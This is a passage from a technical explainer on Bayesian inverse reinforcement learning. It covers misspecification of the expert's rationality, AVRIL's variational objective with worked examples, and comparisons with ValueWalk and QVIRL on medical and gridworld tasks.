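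A change in probabilities also leaves the baseline of the rewards undetermined. *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates* (Ortega, 2026) considers a starting distribution that shifts in response to new information, where the resulting distribution maximises reward minus a KL penalty and is also an exact Bayesian posterior. Suppose there are two possible responses, and the probability of one rises from 0.2 to 0.4 while the other falls from 0.8 to 0.6. The logarithms of the ratios of new to old probability are 0.69 and −0.29. If nothing follows the response and the penalty has a weight of one, the rewards could be 0.69 and −0.29, 0.98 and 0, or 3.69 and 2.71. The shift determines only the gap of 0.98 between the rewards, so someone has to choose the zero point.

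### Errors in the assumed rationality

So far the expert has followed the assumed model. Real experts do not, and the simplest error in the model is a wrong value of β. The Boltzmann likelihood depends only on the product of β and the Q-values, so Q-values of (2, 0, 0) with β = 1 and (0.4, 0, 0) with β = 5 both give A a probability of 0.787. Demonstrations therefore cannot determine both β and the scale of the rewards.

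A wrong β does little harm if the rewards can take any scale, because the learner can rescale them to compensate. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, and Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, find that using any wrong β in the Boltzmann model also preserves this ranking. Ghosal and colleagues' warning against setting β too high applies when the scale is fixed. Their learner chose from a fixed list of candidate rewards, so it could not shrink the rewards to compensate.

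The three-candidate example shows how badly a wrong value of β can mislead the learner. Suppose the expert's true reward function is (2, 0, 0) with β = 1, and the expert's ten answers are eight As, one B and one C. A learner that assumes β = 1 gives the true reward function a posterior probability of 99 per cent. A learner that assumes β = 5 gives 99.99 per cent to (0, 0, 0), the reward function of an expert with no preference. With β = 5, an expert who prefers A should write B or C only about once in 11,000 answers, so two such answers outweigh the eight As.

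The second posterior is wrong and also more confident than the first. A posterior represents uncertainty only among the reward functions that the assumed model allows, so its width does not account for the possibility that the model is wrong. The developer could include several values of β in the calculation, but the larger set of models might still omit the correct one.

In this case a simple check would reveal the problem, because an expert with no preference would have only a 0.3 per cent chance of writing A at least eight times out of ten. Other errors are harder to find. The denominator of the Boltzmann likelihood covers every possible response, whereas a person writing an e-mail probably considers only a handful. If the expert never thought of response C, its absence from the data is no evidence that the expert thinks less of it. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse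 Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites earlier work in which wrong assumptions about the available options were in some cases catastrophic. It also notes that people often avoid risk and discount delayed rewards in ways that the standard models leave out.

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity*, Skalse and Abate conclude that even a slight error in the model of the demonstrator can make the inferred reward badly wrong. Their measure of error is zero when two reward functions rank all policies identically, so it ignores harmless differences such as shaping. However, they call a model robust only if the error stays small for every possible reward function, so a model can fail this test even if its typical error is small. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) used a cruder standard, which counts two reward functions as either equivalent or not, and found the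 Boltzmann model substantially more robust than the assumption of a perfect expert, which tolerated no misspecification.

### Separating values from irrationality

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that, without further assumptions, we cannot avoid these errors by using the same demonstrations to learn how the expert makes decisions. They describe a person by a reward function and a "planner", a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. An expert who writes polite e-mails may value courtesy and be good at achieving it, or may value rudeness and be consistently bad at it. In the three-response example, the reward function (−2, 0, 0) with β = −1 gives A a probability of 0.787, exactly as (2,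 0, 0) does with β = 1.

Observing the person in more environments does not rule out that they value rudeness, because someone who values rudeness could fail to be rude in all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring simple explanations does not rule it out either. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Reversing the sign of both adds almost nothing to that length, so the explanation in which the person values politeness and achieves it is about as simple as the one in which they value rudeness and always fail at it.

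Some absurd explanations are close to the simplest possible. Any program that specifies a planner and a reward can also generate the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour. Given that description, a few more lines define a person who gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever they actually do. A sensible explanation probably needs a longer program, because it would have to specify, for instance, why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this as a conjecture. The rest of the argument depends on measuring length in a reasonable programming language.

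People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgements often agree, so they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" and still hope that a few of them, combined with enough data, will make it possible to learn values. One is that β is positive, which rules out the failed rude expert. The dispute is then over how much to assume. The full Boltzmann formula makes the reward easy to infer but is certainly wrong in detail. Weaker assumptions are more likely to be true but rule out fewer reward functions.

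Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) make a weaker assumption in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*. They assume only an upper limit on how much reward each demonstrator loses compared with the best possible behaviour, with no formula for mistakes. They then keep every reward function that respects all the limits. A new demonstrator can shrink this set but never enlarge it. For example, suppose earlier demonstrators have covered 50 combinations of state and action, and a new one spends a tenth of the time on others. With rewards scaled to add up to one, the set is certain to shrink if the new demonstrator's limit is below 0.1 / 50 = 0.002. Kim and colleagues also proved that imperfect demonstrators can together reveal nearly as much as an optimal one, even if none is close to optimal, as long as their behaviour rules out enough of the wrong rewards.

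A limit that is too strict can exclude the true reward. A reward function that values everything equally always remains in the set, because all behaviour is optimal under it. The developer therefore needs a further rule to choose among the remaining reward functions.

### Showing and doing

Experts who know that someone will learn from them may also behave differently. Ho, Littman and colleagues tested this in *Showing versus Doing* (2016). Sixty people moved through a grid with three possible goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching the right goal, and others for how well a partner did after watching them. Out of three chances to take a route that made the goal clearer to an observer, the second group took 1.82 on average and the first took 1.05. In a second experiment, some coloured tiles lost participants points and others were safe. People who were showing the task made detours across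 the safe colours and walked in loops to point them out.

In the model that Ho and colleagues propose, an expert is more likely to give a demonstration the more posterior probability it would lead an observer to assign to the true reward. Suppose an expert has no preference among the three responses and wants to convey this to someone who is considering the three original candidates. C is the best choice, because neither of the other candidates favours it. In the simplest version of the model, where a demonstration's probability is proportional to that posterior probability, the expert writes C 53 per cent of the time instead of a third. A learner that treats these answers as ordinary choices, and also considers the reward function (0, 0, 1), would eventually infer that the expert prefers C.

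The mismatch can also help. In the second experiment, a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which assumed that people were simply doing the task, recovered the rewards more accurately from people who were demonstrating it than from people who were only doing it. This is encouraging for language models, because contractors who write answers as training data know they are teaching. But the tiles had only eight combinations of safe and dangerous colours, and it is unclear whether the benefit would carry over to a quality like tact.

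## Learning the reward distribution and the policy together

Ramachandran and Amir's sampler has to solve a planning problem for every reward function it considers. Chan and van der Schaar avoid this with Approximate Variational Reward Imitation Learning (AVRIL), which trains two neural networks together on the recorded demonstrations. One outputs a probability distribution over the reward in each state, and the other outputs Q-values, which serve as the policy. Chan and van der Schaar designed AVRIL for settings such as intensive care, where nobody may test a half-trained policy on patients, so it needs no simulator or trial runs.

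### A Gaussian for each reward

AVRIL does not sample from the posterior p(R | D). It searches a family of simple distributions for the one closest to the posterior, which makes it a variational approximation. A neural network called the encoder takes a state and outputs a mean μ and a variance σ². The approximate posterior for the reward in that state is then

q(R) = N(μ, σ²),

a normal distribution with that mean and variance. The developer can also give the encoder the action, so that different actions in one state can have different rewards. Before any demonstrations, each reward has a normal prior with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

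Using a network removes two of the older samplers' limits. The reward no longer has to be a weighted sum of features, so it could, for example, favour politeness only in short answers. The number of states also no longer matters, because the encoder gives an output for any state, including those absent from the demonstrations.

However, the encoder does not output covariances between rewards, so it cannot represent that demonstrations determine the differences between rewards better than their overall level.

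### The evidence lower bound

"Closest" here means having the smallest KL divergence from q to the posterior. Nobody can calculate this divergence directly, because the posterior contains the intractable p(D). Substituting Bayes' theorem into the divergence gives a way round:

log p(D) = ELBO + KL(q ‖ p(R | D)), where

ELBO = E_q[log p(D | R)] − KL(q ‖ p(R)).

E_q means the average over reward functions drawn from q. The left-hand side, log p(D), does not depend on q, so any change to q that raises the ELBO lowers the divergence from the posterior by the same amount. A KL divergence is never negative, so the ELBO never exceeds log p(D). Statisticians call p(D) the evidence, which is why the ELBO is named the "evidence lower bound".

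The three-response example is small enough that we can check this. After one demonstration of A, p(D) is 0.409, the average of the three likelihoods, and its logarithm is −0.89. The table compares three choices of q, with rounded figures.

| Choice of q | Expected log-likelihood | Divergence from prior | ELBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prior, one third each | −1.19 | 0 | −1.19 |
| Certain of (2, 0, 0) | −0.24 | 1.10 | −1.34 |
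| The exact posterior | −0.65 | 0.25 | −0.89 |

A distribution that puts all its probability on (2, 0, 0) explains the demonstration best, but it is so far from the prior that it scores worst. The exact posterior reaches the upper limit on the score.

### Why the likelihood needs Q-values

To maximise the ELBO, a training program must know how it changes when the encoder's weights change. For the divergence from the prior this is easy, because a formula gives it for each reward:

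KL = ½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²).

The expected log-likelihood is harder to differentiate. The program can draw a reward by adding σ times a random number to the mean μ, then calculate how much the log-likelihood would change if μ were slightly higher. But the Boltzmann likelihood contains Q-values, so this calculation requires the Q-values as a smooth function of the rewards. When each response is a single action, the Q-value is the reward. In a longer task, the Q-value of an action depends on the rewards of all the states that may follow it, and there is no usable formula for it.

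Training a second network to compute the Q-values for each sampled reward function would bring back the planning problem at every step. The program would also have to trace the effect of the encoder's weights through every update in the second network's training. Chan and van der Schaar rule this out as "extremely impractical".

### One Q-network and a consistency constraint

AVRIL instead trains one Q-network, Q_θ, with weights θ, and uses its Q-values in place of separate Q-values for each sampled reward function. Chan and van der Schaar concede that this is "theoretically suspect", because each set of Q-values belongs to one reward function and so cannot reflect a whole distribution. They settle for a policy that reflects the expected reward.

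After this replacement, the likelihood term in the ELBO depends only on the Q-network, and the divergence from the prior depends only on the encoder. Maximising the ELBO would train the Q-network to copy the expert and the encoder to reproduce the prior, so the demonstrations would have no effect on the reward distribution.

A constraint on the implied reward links the two networks:

E[−log q(Q_θ(s, a) − γ Q_θ(s', a'))] < ε.

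The implied reward must, on average, have a high enough probability density under the encoder's distribution, and a smaller ε makes this requirement stricter. The next action a' comes from the recorded demonstration, so the Q-values are those of the expert's own policy, whereas Ramachandran and Amir's likelihood used those of the optimal policy.

The usual way to handle such a constraint is to add it to the objective with a weight, called a Lagrange multiplier. The developer then chooses the weight λ (lambda) directly and no longer needs ε. AVRIL maximises the sum, over all recorded transitions (s, a, s', a'), of

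log [exp(β Q_θ(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q_θ(s, b))] − KL(q(R(s, a)) ‖ p(R(s, a))) + λ log q(Q_θ(s, a) − γ Q_θ(s', a')).

The three terms are a behaviour term, which measures how well the Q-values predict the expert's action; a prior term, which measures how far the reward distribution has moved from the prior; and a consistency term, which measures how well the two networks agree.

During training, the program repeatedly draws a small batch of transitions, calculates the objective, and adjusts both sets of weights to raise it, until the objective stops improving. Chan and van der Schaar's published code includes an example with 5,000 steps of 64 transitions each. In 2024, Bajgar and colleagues found that AVRIL took one to five minutes to train on simple control tasks, while their own sampler, ValueWalk, took 2 to 19 hours. Each network learns from the other while both are changing, which complicates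 training. Cai and colleagues, who later adapted AVRIL to language models, point out that reinforcement learning normally keeps the reward fixed while it trains the Q-values.

### One transition worked through

Suppose the expert can take two actions in some state. The Q-network gives them values of 3 and 2, and the expert takes the first. The Q-value of the expert's next action is 2, and γ is 0.9, so the implied reward is 3 − 0.9 × 2 = 1.2. The encoder outputs a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 for this reward. Both β and λ are 1.

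| Term | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | log [e³ / (e³ + e²)] | −0.31 |
| Prior | −½ (1² + 0.25 − 1 − log 0.25) | −0.82 |
| Consistency | −½ log(2π × 0.25) − (1.2 − 1)² / (2 × 0.25) | −0.31 |
| Total | | −1.44 |

Suppose every number in this example can change independently, and we take one gradient step of size 0.1 on this transition alone. The behaviour term raises the Q-value of the action taken and lowers that of the alternative. The consistency term lowers the Q-value of the action taken and raises the next Q-value, which brings the implied reward down towards the encoder's mean. After the step, the current Q-values are 2.95 and 1.97, the next one is 2.07, and the implied reward has fallen from 1.2 to 1.08.

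The encoder also changes. The prior term pulls its mean towards 0 and the consistency term pulls it towards 1.2. The prior term is slightly stronger, so the mean falls to 0.98. The standard deviation falls to 0.48. If the Q-values kept their original values and only the encoder continued training, its mean would settle at 1 and its standard deviation at 0.45 (a variance of 0.2).

### Behavioural cloning with a penalty

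With the behaviour term alone, AVRIL would be behavioural cloning, and the Q-values multiplied by β would be the raw scores of a classifier that predicts the expert's next action. Behavioural cloning does not determine the overall level of these scores in each state. Raising the Q-values in the example from 3 and 2 to 8 and 7 leaves the behaviour term at −0.31, but it changes the implied reward to 6.2 and lowers the consistency term from −0.31 to −54. The consistency term therefore makes AVRIL's objective favour some levels of the scores over others.

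Chan and van der Schaar describe the effect in their Proposition 1. It assumes that the encoder's mean equals the implied reward exactly. With a standard normal prior, the divergence from the prior is then

½ (Q_θ(s, a) − γ Q_θ(s', a'))² + g(σ²),

where g depends only on the variance. The prior thus penalises half the squared implied reward, which is 0.72 in the example. An implied reward contains the Q-value of the next step, so the penalty gives the policy information about what follows each action, which behavioural cloning ignores.

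Penalising implied rewards predates Chan and van der Schaar's work. *SQIL* (2019), which presents another imitation method, discusses an earlier penalty on the absolute size of the implied rewards and likewise justifies it as a way to bring in information about transitions. Chan and van der Schaar call their penalty a sparsity regulator, but it squares the implied rewards, which mainly discourages large ones. A penalty on absolute values is better at making many rewards exactly zero.

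The proposition's assumption is also stricter than the constraint used in training. In the worked example, the encoder settled at a mean of 1 when the implied reward was 1.2. If the encoder can adjust freely to each transition and λ is 1, the resulting penalty is half the square of the implied reward when that reward is between −1 and 1, and grows linearly with its magnitude outside that range.

In *Strictly Batch Imitation Learning by Energy-based Distribution Matching*, Jarrett, Bica and van der Schaar (2020) objected that penalties on implied rewards add bias. Chan and van der Schaar maintain that their penalty need not bias the policy, because it can act on the level of the scores, which was otherwise unconstrained.

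Their argument holds in the extreme case where no state occurs twice in the demonstrations and the Q-network can raise or lower all the Q-values in one state together without changing those in other states. In the worked transition, lowering both current Q-values by 1.2, to 1.8 and 0.8, makes the implied reward zero and leaves the probabilities of the two actions unchanged. One can do the same for every transition by starting at the end of each demonstration and working backwards. The penalty is then at its minimum, and the policy is the one behavioural cloning would have learned.

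But in this case every demonstrated step has a learned reward with mean zero, so the reward contains no information about what the expert wants. A real network can't set each level separately, because it gives similar outputs for similar states and some tasks return to the same state many times. These restrictions allow the learned rewards to differ from zero and carry information about what the expert wants, but they also allow the penalty to change the policy, which can introduce bias.

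### What happens to the uncertainty

The ELBO averages the log-likelihood over sampled reward functions, whereas AVRIL calculates it for a single set of Q-values. In the worked transition, the gap between the two Q-values is 1 and the log-likelihood of the expert's action is −0.31. If the gap were equally likely to be 0 or 2, its average would still be 1, but the average log-likelihood would be −0.41. Uncertainty about the gap therefore lowers the ELBO's average log-likelihood. This reduction grows with each further demonstration, while the divergence from the prior counts only once, so more data make the variational posterior narrower.

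AVRIL's behaviour term does not contain the encoder's variance, so only the prior and consistency terms determine how wide the reward distribution is. Chan and van der Schaar do not derive this width, but it follows from their objective in a simple case.

Take a demonstrated state and action whose implied reward is always zero, as in the extreme case above. Assume that the encoder can choose its outputs for this reward freely. The best mean is then zero. Leaving out constants, the prior term contributes ½ log σ² − ½ σ², and the consistency term contributes −½ λ log σ². Their sum is

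½ (1 − λ) log σ² − ½ σ².

Setting the derivative with respect to σ² to zero gives

(1 − λ) / (2σ²) − ½ = 0, so σ² = 1 − λ.

The fitted variance is 0.8 when λ is 0.2 and 0.1 when λ is 0.9. If λ is 1 or more, no positive variance maximises the objective, and the distribution collapses towards a single point. If λ is above 1, the objective rises without limit as the variance shrinks, so, unlike the ELBO, it can't be a lower bound on log p(D).

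The developer's choice of the weight λ determines the reported uncertainty, however many demonstrations there are. If the same transition occurs 100 times, the prior and consistency terms both grow a hundredfold and the best variance is still 1 − λ. Counting the prior term only once for each reward, as the ELBO does, would not solve the problem. The best variance after n visits would then be 1 − nλ, which reaches zero at the tenth visit if λ is 0.1, even if those visits provide little information about the reward.

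The width can also come from chance events in the environment rather than uncertainty about the reward. Suppose the implied reward at some state is 1 on half of the visits and −1 on the other half, because the same action leads to different next states. The same calculation gives a best variance of 1 for every value of λ and any number of visits. This is as wide as the prior, and it would remain so even if the demonstrations were enough to determine the reward.

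These results assume an encoder that can fit each reward separately, so a real network may behave differently. Still, when Bajgar and colleagues tested AVRIL in 2026, a low λ also tended to return the reward distribution to the prior, and a high λ tended to make it collapse. They also note that Chan and van der Schaar give no rule for choosing λ.

### Matching doctors' decisions

The main experiments use MIMIC-III (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016, *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database*), a database of patient records from the critical care units of one large hospital. It includes vital signs, medications and laboratory measurements. Chan and van der Schaar used daily records of patients' conditions and treatments. In one task, the policy decides whether to put the patient on a ventilator. In a harder task, it also decides whether to give antibiotics, so there are four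 possible actions.

Nobody knows the true reward behind these decisions, so the researchers measured action matching, the percentage of decisions in held-out records on which the policy agrees with the doctors. The table compares AVRIL with behavioural cloning and with Jarrett and colleagues' energy-based distribution matching (EDM), which trains a policy together with a model of which states the expert tends to visit. The figures for random choice come from Jarrett and colleagues' experiments on the same two tasks.

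| Method | Ventilator | Ventilator and antibiotics |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 49.8% | 25.1% |
| Behavioural cloning | 87.3% | 70.0% |
| EDM | 88.2% | 71.6% |
| New policy trained on AVRIL's reward | 87.5% | 71.8% |
| AVRIL | 89.1% | 75.4% |

AVRIL had the highest accuracy in both tasks. Its lead in the ventilator task is doubtful, because Jarrett and colleagues reported 89.1 per cent for EDM in their own paper, the same as AVRIL's figure. They reported 72.0 per cent for EDM in the four-action task, so AVRIL still leads there by more than three percentage points.

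These scores measure the policy and are weak evidence about the reward distribution. Behavioural cloning, which infers no reward, still agrees with the doctors on 87 per cent of ventilator decisions. AVRIL's advantage suggests that the extra terms help the policy, perhaps only by discouraging overfitting.

To test AVRIL's learned reward, Chan and van der Schaar treated it as the true reward and trained a new Q-network on it, again using only the recorded data. The new policy was less accurate than AVRIL's but slightly more accurate than behavioural cloning. For ventilation, however, its area under the curve was 0.904, lower than the 0.916 for behavioural cloning. This area is the probability that a policy gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who received the treatment than to one who did not.

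The learned reward therefore contains much of the information needed to reproduce the doctors' decisions, but it may not capture their aims. If a reward can depend on the action, it could be high for whatever doctors usually do in each state, and a policy trained on it would match their decisions too. The test also does not measure the benefit of keeping a distribution over rewards, because training a policy this way requires only one reward function.

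Chan and van der Schaar also found that, for an otherwise average patient, the reward for ventilation rose sharply as blood oxygen fell below the average for intensive care. They then trained a simpler version in which the reward was a weighted sum of measurements and did not depend on the action. Blood pressure had the largest weight. Both results are medically plausible, and the weighted sum is much easier to inspect than a neural network.

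Chan and van der Schaar expect the policy to be worse when the reward can depend on the action as well as the state. With a state-only reward, the Q-network has to account for the consequences of each action, whereas with a state-action reward, some of that information ends up in the reward.

### Control tasks and a gridworld

Chan and van der Schaar tested AVRIL on three standard simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a moving cart, swinging up a jointed arm and landing a spacecraft. The true reward is known in these tasks, so they could measure how well the learned policy performed. The expert demonstrations came from policies already trained by reinforcement learning, and AVRIL received 1, 3, 7, 10 or 15 trajectories (recordings of complete attempts). To make the tasks harder, the researchers kept only every 20th step for the pole and the arm, and every fifth for the spacecraft. They ran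 each learned policy for 300 attempts and repeated the procedure ten times with different demonstrations.

AVRIL reached the expert's level in all three tasks with the trajectories available, although some methods designed only for imitation needed fewer. The other methods could also reach that level given enough data. Chan and van der Schaar left earlier Bayesian methods out of these comparisons because the repeated planning those methods require would have taken too long.

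They could compare the learned reward with the true one only in a small gridworld of 100 squares, where the reward was 1 in one corner and 0 everywhere else. They presented the results as maps scaled so that the largest value was 1. The learned mean was highest in the correct corner, but it was also 0.8 and 0.5 in two squares where the true reward was 0. The scaled standard deviations in those squares were also 0.8 and 0.5, so the uncertainty gave some warning of both errors.

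The standard deviation was close to its maximum in squares that the expert rarely or never visited, and close to its minimum along the busiest routes. Chan and van der Schaar take this as evidence that AVRIL shows where it has too little data. But in the corner with the reward, where the expert spent the most time, the standard deviation was half the maximum. The gradual change between rarely and frequently visited squares is also hard to explain from the objective alone, since the best variance in the calculation above does not depend on the number of visits. Training may have updated the rarely visited squares less often. The maps cannot show whether the standard deviations are the right size, because Chan and van der Schaar did not compute the exact posterior for this grid.

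## How close the joint approximation comes to the true posterior

ValueWalk, a 2024 sampler by Bajgar and colleagues, can provide the missing comparison on small problems, where it is fast enough to draw reward functions from the true posterior. Like AVRIL, it obtains rewards from Q-values by subtraction, but it treats the Q-values as well as the rewards as uncertain.

### Sampling Q-values instead of rewards

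PolicyWalk proposes a reward function and then plans, whereas ValueWalk proposes Q-values. ValueWalk calculates the likelihood from those Q-values and uses the rewards only for the prior.

With a finite number of states, we can list all the Q-values in a vector Q and all the rewards in a vector R. The subtraction, a rearranged form of what is known as the Bellman equation, becomes

R = (I − γP) Q,

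where I is the identity matrix. Each entry of P is the probability that one state-action pair leads to another, given that the agent always takes the action with the highest Q-value.

The prior is a density over rewards, but the sampler moves through Q-values, so it has to convert one density into the other:

p(Q) = p_R((I − γP) Q) × det(I − γP).

The determinant corrects for the change in probability density when rewards are converted to Q-values. If a state has a single action that leads back to the same state, and γ = 0.9, the reward is Q − 0.9Q = 0.1Q, so rewards between 0 and 1 correspond to Q-values between 0 and 10. The same probability is spread over ten times the width, so its density must be a tenth as high, and the determinant is 0.1. In text generation the determinant always equals 1, because appending a token never leads back to an earlier text. Bajgar and colleagues found that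 leaving the determinant out made little difference to their samples.

Multiplying p(Q) by the Boltzmann likelihood gives the posterior density, up to a constant. Replacing the strict choice of the best action with a softmax, which gives that action most of the weight, makes the calculation differentiable. A program can then compute the gradient, the direction in which the density rises fastest. To compute the full gradient, PolicyWalk would have to differentiate through a planning algorithm. ValueWalk uses the gradient in Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which moves the current sample like a ball rolling over a landscape shaped by the posterior. The sample can travel far and still end somewhere probable, whereas PolicyWalk moves one small step at a time.

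On a grid of nine squares, PolicyWalk and ValueWalk produced matching distributions for all nine rewards. On the grid of 144 squares, ValueWalk took 0.77 seconds to generate the equivalent of one independent sample, while PolicyWalk took 246 seconds. PolicyWalk still took 18 seconds when Bajgar and colleagues gave it an approximate gradient and the same Hamiltonian sampler as ValueWalk, so working with Q-values accounts for the remaining 24-fold difference.

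These samples also showed dependence between rewards, which a separate normal distribution for each reward cannot represent. The expert in the nine-square grid always walked to the exit, which could mean that the exit has a positive reward or that the expert was escaping negative rewards on the other squares. ValueWalk's samples included both explanations, and the exit's reward was negative only in samples where other rewards were negative too. AVRIL's distributions were much narrower for some squares, and the true rewards of the exit and of a dangerous square were both extremely improbable under them. Bajgar and colleagues attribute the narrowness to AVRIL's use of a single set of Q-values.

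### A joint distribution over Q-values

ValueWalk still needs hours for simple control tasks, so Bajgar and colleagues developed Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning (QVIRL), presented at the 2026 Reinforcement Learning Conference. Like AVRIL, QVIRL fits an approximate distribution by gradient descent, but it fits one over the optimal Q-values and derives the distribution over rewards from it.

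For each state and action, a neural network outputs a mean, a standard deviation and a short list of numbers called an embedding. The closer two embeddings are, the more strongly the corresponding Q-values correlate. These outputs define a joint normal distribution over the Q-values of any set of states and actions.

The correlations matter because demonstrations reveal the gaps between Q-values but not their level. Suppose two actions have Q-values with means of 3 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 2. If the Q-values are independent, the gap has a standard deviation of 2.8, so either action could plausibly be better. If their correlation is 0.99, the gap has a standard deviation of 0.28, so the first action is almost certainly better, even though its Q-value could plausibly be anywhere from −1 to 7.

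To calculate the likelihood, QVIRL needs the Boltzmann probability of the expert's action averaged over this distribution. No exact formula exists, so it uses an approximation from earlier work. For two actions, this is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β Δ / √(1 + 3β²v/π²))),

where Δ is the gap between the means and v is the variance of the gap. In the example, with β = 1, the first action has a probability of 0.73 with the correlation and 0.63 without it. A method that ignored correlations could still fit an expert who nearly always chose the first action, but it would have to exaggerate the gap or become too confident about the level of both Q-values. Bajgar and colleagues compared the approximation with averages of 10,000 random draws and found it reasonably good, though less accurate when the correlation was low.

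The reward also depends on the value of the next state, which is the highest Q-value there. The highest of several normally distributed quantities is not normally distributed, so QVIRL approximates it with a method that Charles Clark published in 1961. The method calculates the exact mean and variance of the higher of two normally distributed quantities, treats the result as normal, and repeats the step with each remaining quantity. For two independent Q-values with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the higher one has a mean of 0.56 and a standard deviation of 0.83. A simpler option is to use the distribution of whichever action has the highest mean. In this example, that would set the mean of the next state's value to 0 and, with γ = 0.9, make the inferred reward 0.51 too high. Bajgar and colleagues found that this shortcut usually works well too, because one action is clearly the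 best in most states.

The reward now has an approximately normal distribution. If V is the value of the next state and the transition is deterministic, its moments are

mean of R = mean of Q − γ × mean of V,

variance of R = Var(Q) − 2γ Cov(Q, V) + γ² Var(V).

A reward can be fairly certain even when Q and V are both uncertain, if they are strongly correlated. Suppose Q has a mean of 3, V has a mean of 2, both have a standard deviation of 2, and γ is 0.9. The reward then has a mean of 1.2. Its standard deviation is 2.7 if Q and V are independent, but only 0.63 if their correlation is 0.95.

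### When more data may not help

QVIRL's training objective is the sum of the logarithms of the approximate action probabilities, minus the divergence of the reward distribution from the prior. It resembles the ELBO, but it takes the logarithm of an average probability instead of averaging log-likelihoods. The difference matters when the expert faces the same choice many times.

Suppose an expert repeatedly chooses between two responses and picks the first 73 per cent of the time. With β = 1, the true gap between the two responses' rewards is 1, and with unlimited data the exact posterior shrinks to that value. QVIRL's objective requires only that the average predicted probability be 73 per cent, which a wide distribution over gaps can achieve. If each reward has an independent standard normal prior, the prior on the gap has a standard deviation of 1.41. The distribution that maximises QVIRL's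 objective has a mean of 1.21 and a standard deviation of 1.24, however many more demonstrations the expert gives.

This calculation covers a single choice between two options. It suggests that QVIRL may overstate uncertainty about well-observed choices while still predicting the expert's actions correctly.

QVIRL has no consistency constraint, so it does not need AVRIL's weight λ. On small, finite problems, Bayes' theorem determines how much weight the prior gets. But in continuous tasks, the program estimates the divergence from the prior on small batches of states, and the developer has to choose a weight for it.

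### Coverage on 100 gridworlds

To test both approximations, Bajgar and colleagues generated 100 random 8-by-8 grids. They drew each square's reward from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 3, and used the same distribution as the prior. A simulated Boltzmann expert with β = 2 gave five demonstrations of at most five steps in each grid. They used 5,000 ValueWalk samples per grid as the reference posterior.

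The main measure is how often a 90 per cent credible interval contains the true reward. Since the true rewards came from the prior, a correct posterior's intervals should contain them about 90 per cent of the time. The table also gives the log probability density at the true reward, where higher is better, and the Wasserstein distance, which is how far probability must move, on average, to turn a method's distribution into ValueWalk's.

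| Measure | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards inside the 90% interval | 88.8% | 90.1% | 52.1% |
| Expert's action probabilities inside the 90% interval | 91.0% | 91.3% | 72.7% |
| Log density at the true reward | −2.43 | −2.44 | −7.57 |
| Distance from ValueWalk's rewards | 0 | 0.49 | 1.70 |

Coverage alone is a weak test, because the prior would pass it without any demonstrations. The prior's expected log density is −2.52, so even the reference posterior improved on it by less than 0.1. With at most 25 recorded actions for 64 squares, the demonstrations gave little information about most rewards. QVIRL's good coverage therefore shows that it did not become overconfident on scarce data, but not how it behaves when data are plentiful. AVRIL's result is much more informative. Its density at a typical true reward was roughly 150 times lower than the prior's, so by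 this measure it would have been better to keep the prior and make no inference.

The weight λ explains part of the failure. Bajgar and colleagues ran AVRIL on a separate grid of nine squares with λ = 0.2. In five squares, the standard deviation of the reward fell below 0.2, when it should have been between 40 and 64. Raising λ to 0.5 reduced the standard deviation to less than 0.001 in eight squares. Lowering λ to 0.1 essentially returned the distribution to the prior.

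QVIRL's developers ran this comparison, but they gave AVRIL two advantages. They chose λ on ten other grids to bring AVRIL's rewards as close as possible to ValueWalk's, which a developer without a reference posterior could not do. They also rewrote AVRIL to use the known transition probabilities and to update its rewards in every square, including those the expert never visited. But the test also suited QVIRL, because the prior was normal and the learner knew the expert's exact β. In another experiment with wrong values of β, QVIRL generally did better when it slightly underestimated the expert's reliability than when it overestimated it.

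Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023) also found problems with AVRIL's posterior. In *KD-BIRL*, they tested it on a grid of four squares, one with a reward of 1 and the others with 0. In one of the zero-reward squares, AVRIL's distribution was almost flat. Their method's distribution concentrated much better around the true rewards, but the method also had demonstrations from other tasks with known rewards. Ramachandran and Amir's sampler is a fairer comparison because it came close to the true rewards without that extra data. AVRIL's distribution was too wide in this test, whereas Bajgar and colleagues found it too narrow. Both errors are possible if the width depends on λ.

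### Policies planned on each posterior

A developer may care more about the behaviour a posterior leads to than about its width. Bajgar and colleagues used each posterior in the 100 grids to plan two policies, one that maximises expected return and a risk-averse one that maximises the conditional value at risk (CVaR), here the average return over the worst tenth of the posterior's reward functions.

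In *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) had shown how to find such policies efficiently by linear programming. They preferred CVaR to value at risk, the return at the edge of the worst tenth, because value at risk does not measure how bad the outcomes beyond that edge are. Their method also lets the developer balance CVaR against expected return, since caution alone can lead to absurd behaviour, such as a self-driving car that never joins a busy motorway.

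In the table, a random policy scores 0 under the true reward and the best possible policy scores 100. The last two columns give each policy's score under ValueWalk's posterior on the same scale, so these scores can exceed 100.

| Policy | True reward | Expected return | Worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, expected return | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk, risk-averse | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
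| QVIRL, expected return | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, risk-averse | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL, expected return | −22.2 | 5.4 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL, risk-averse | 36.7 | 27.1 | 14.0 |

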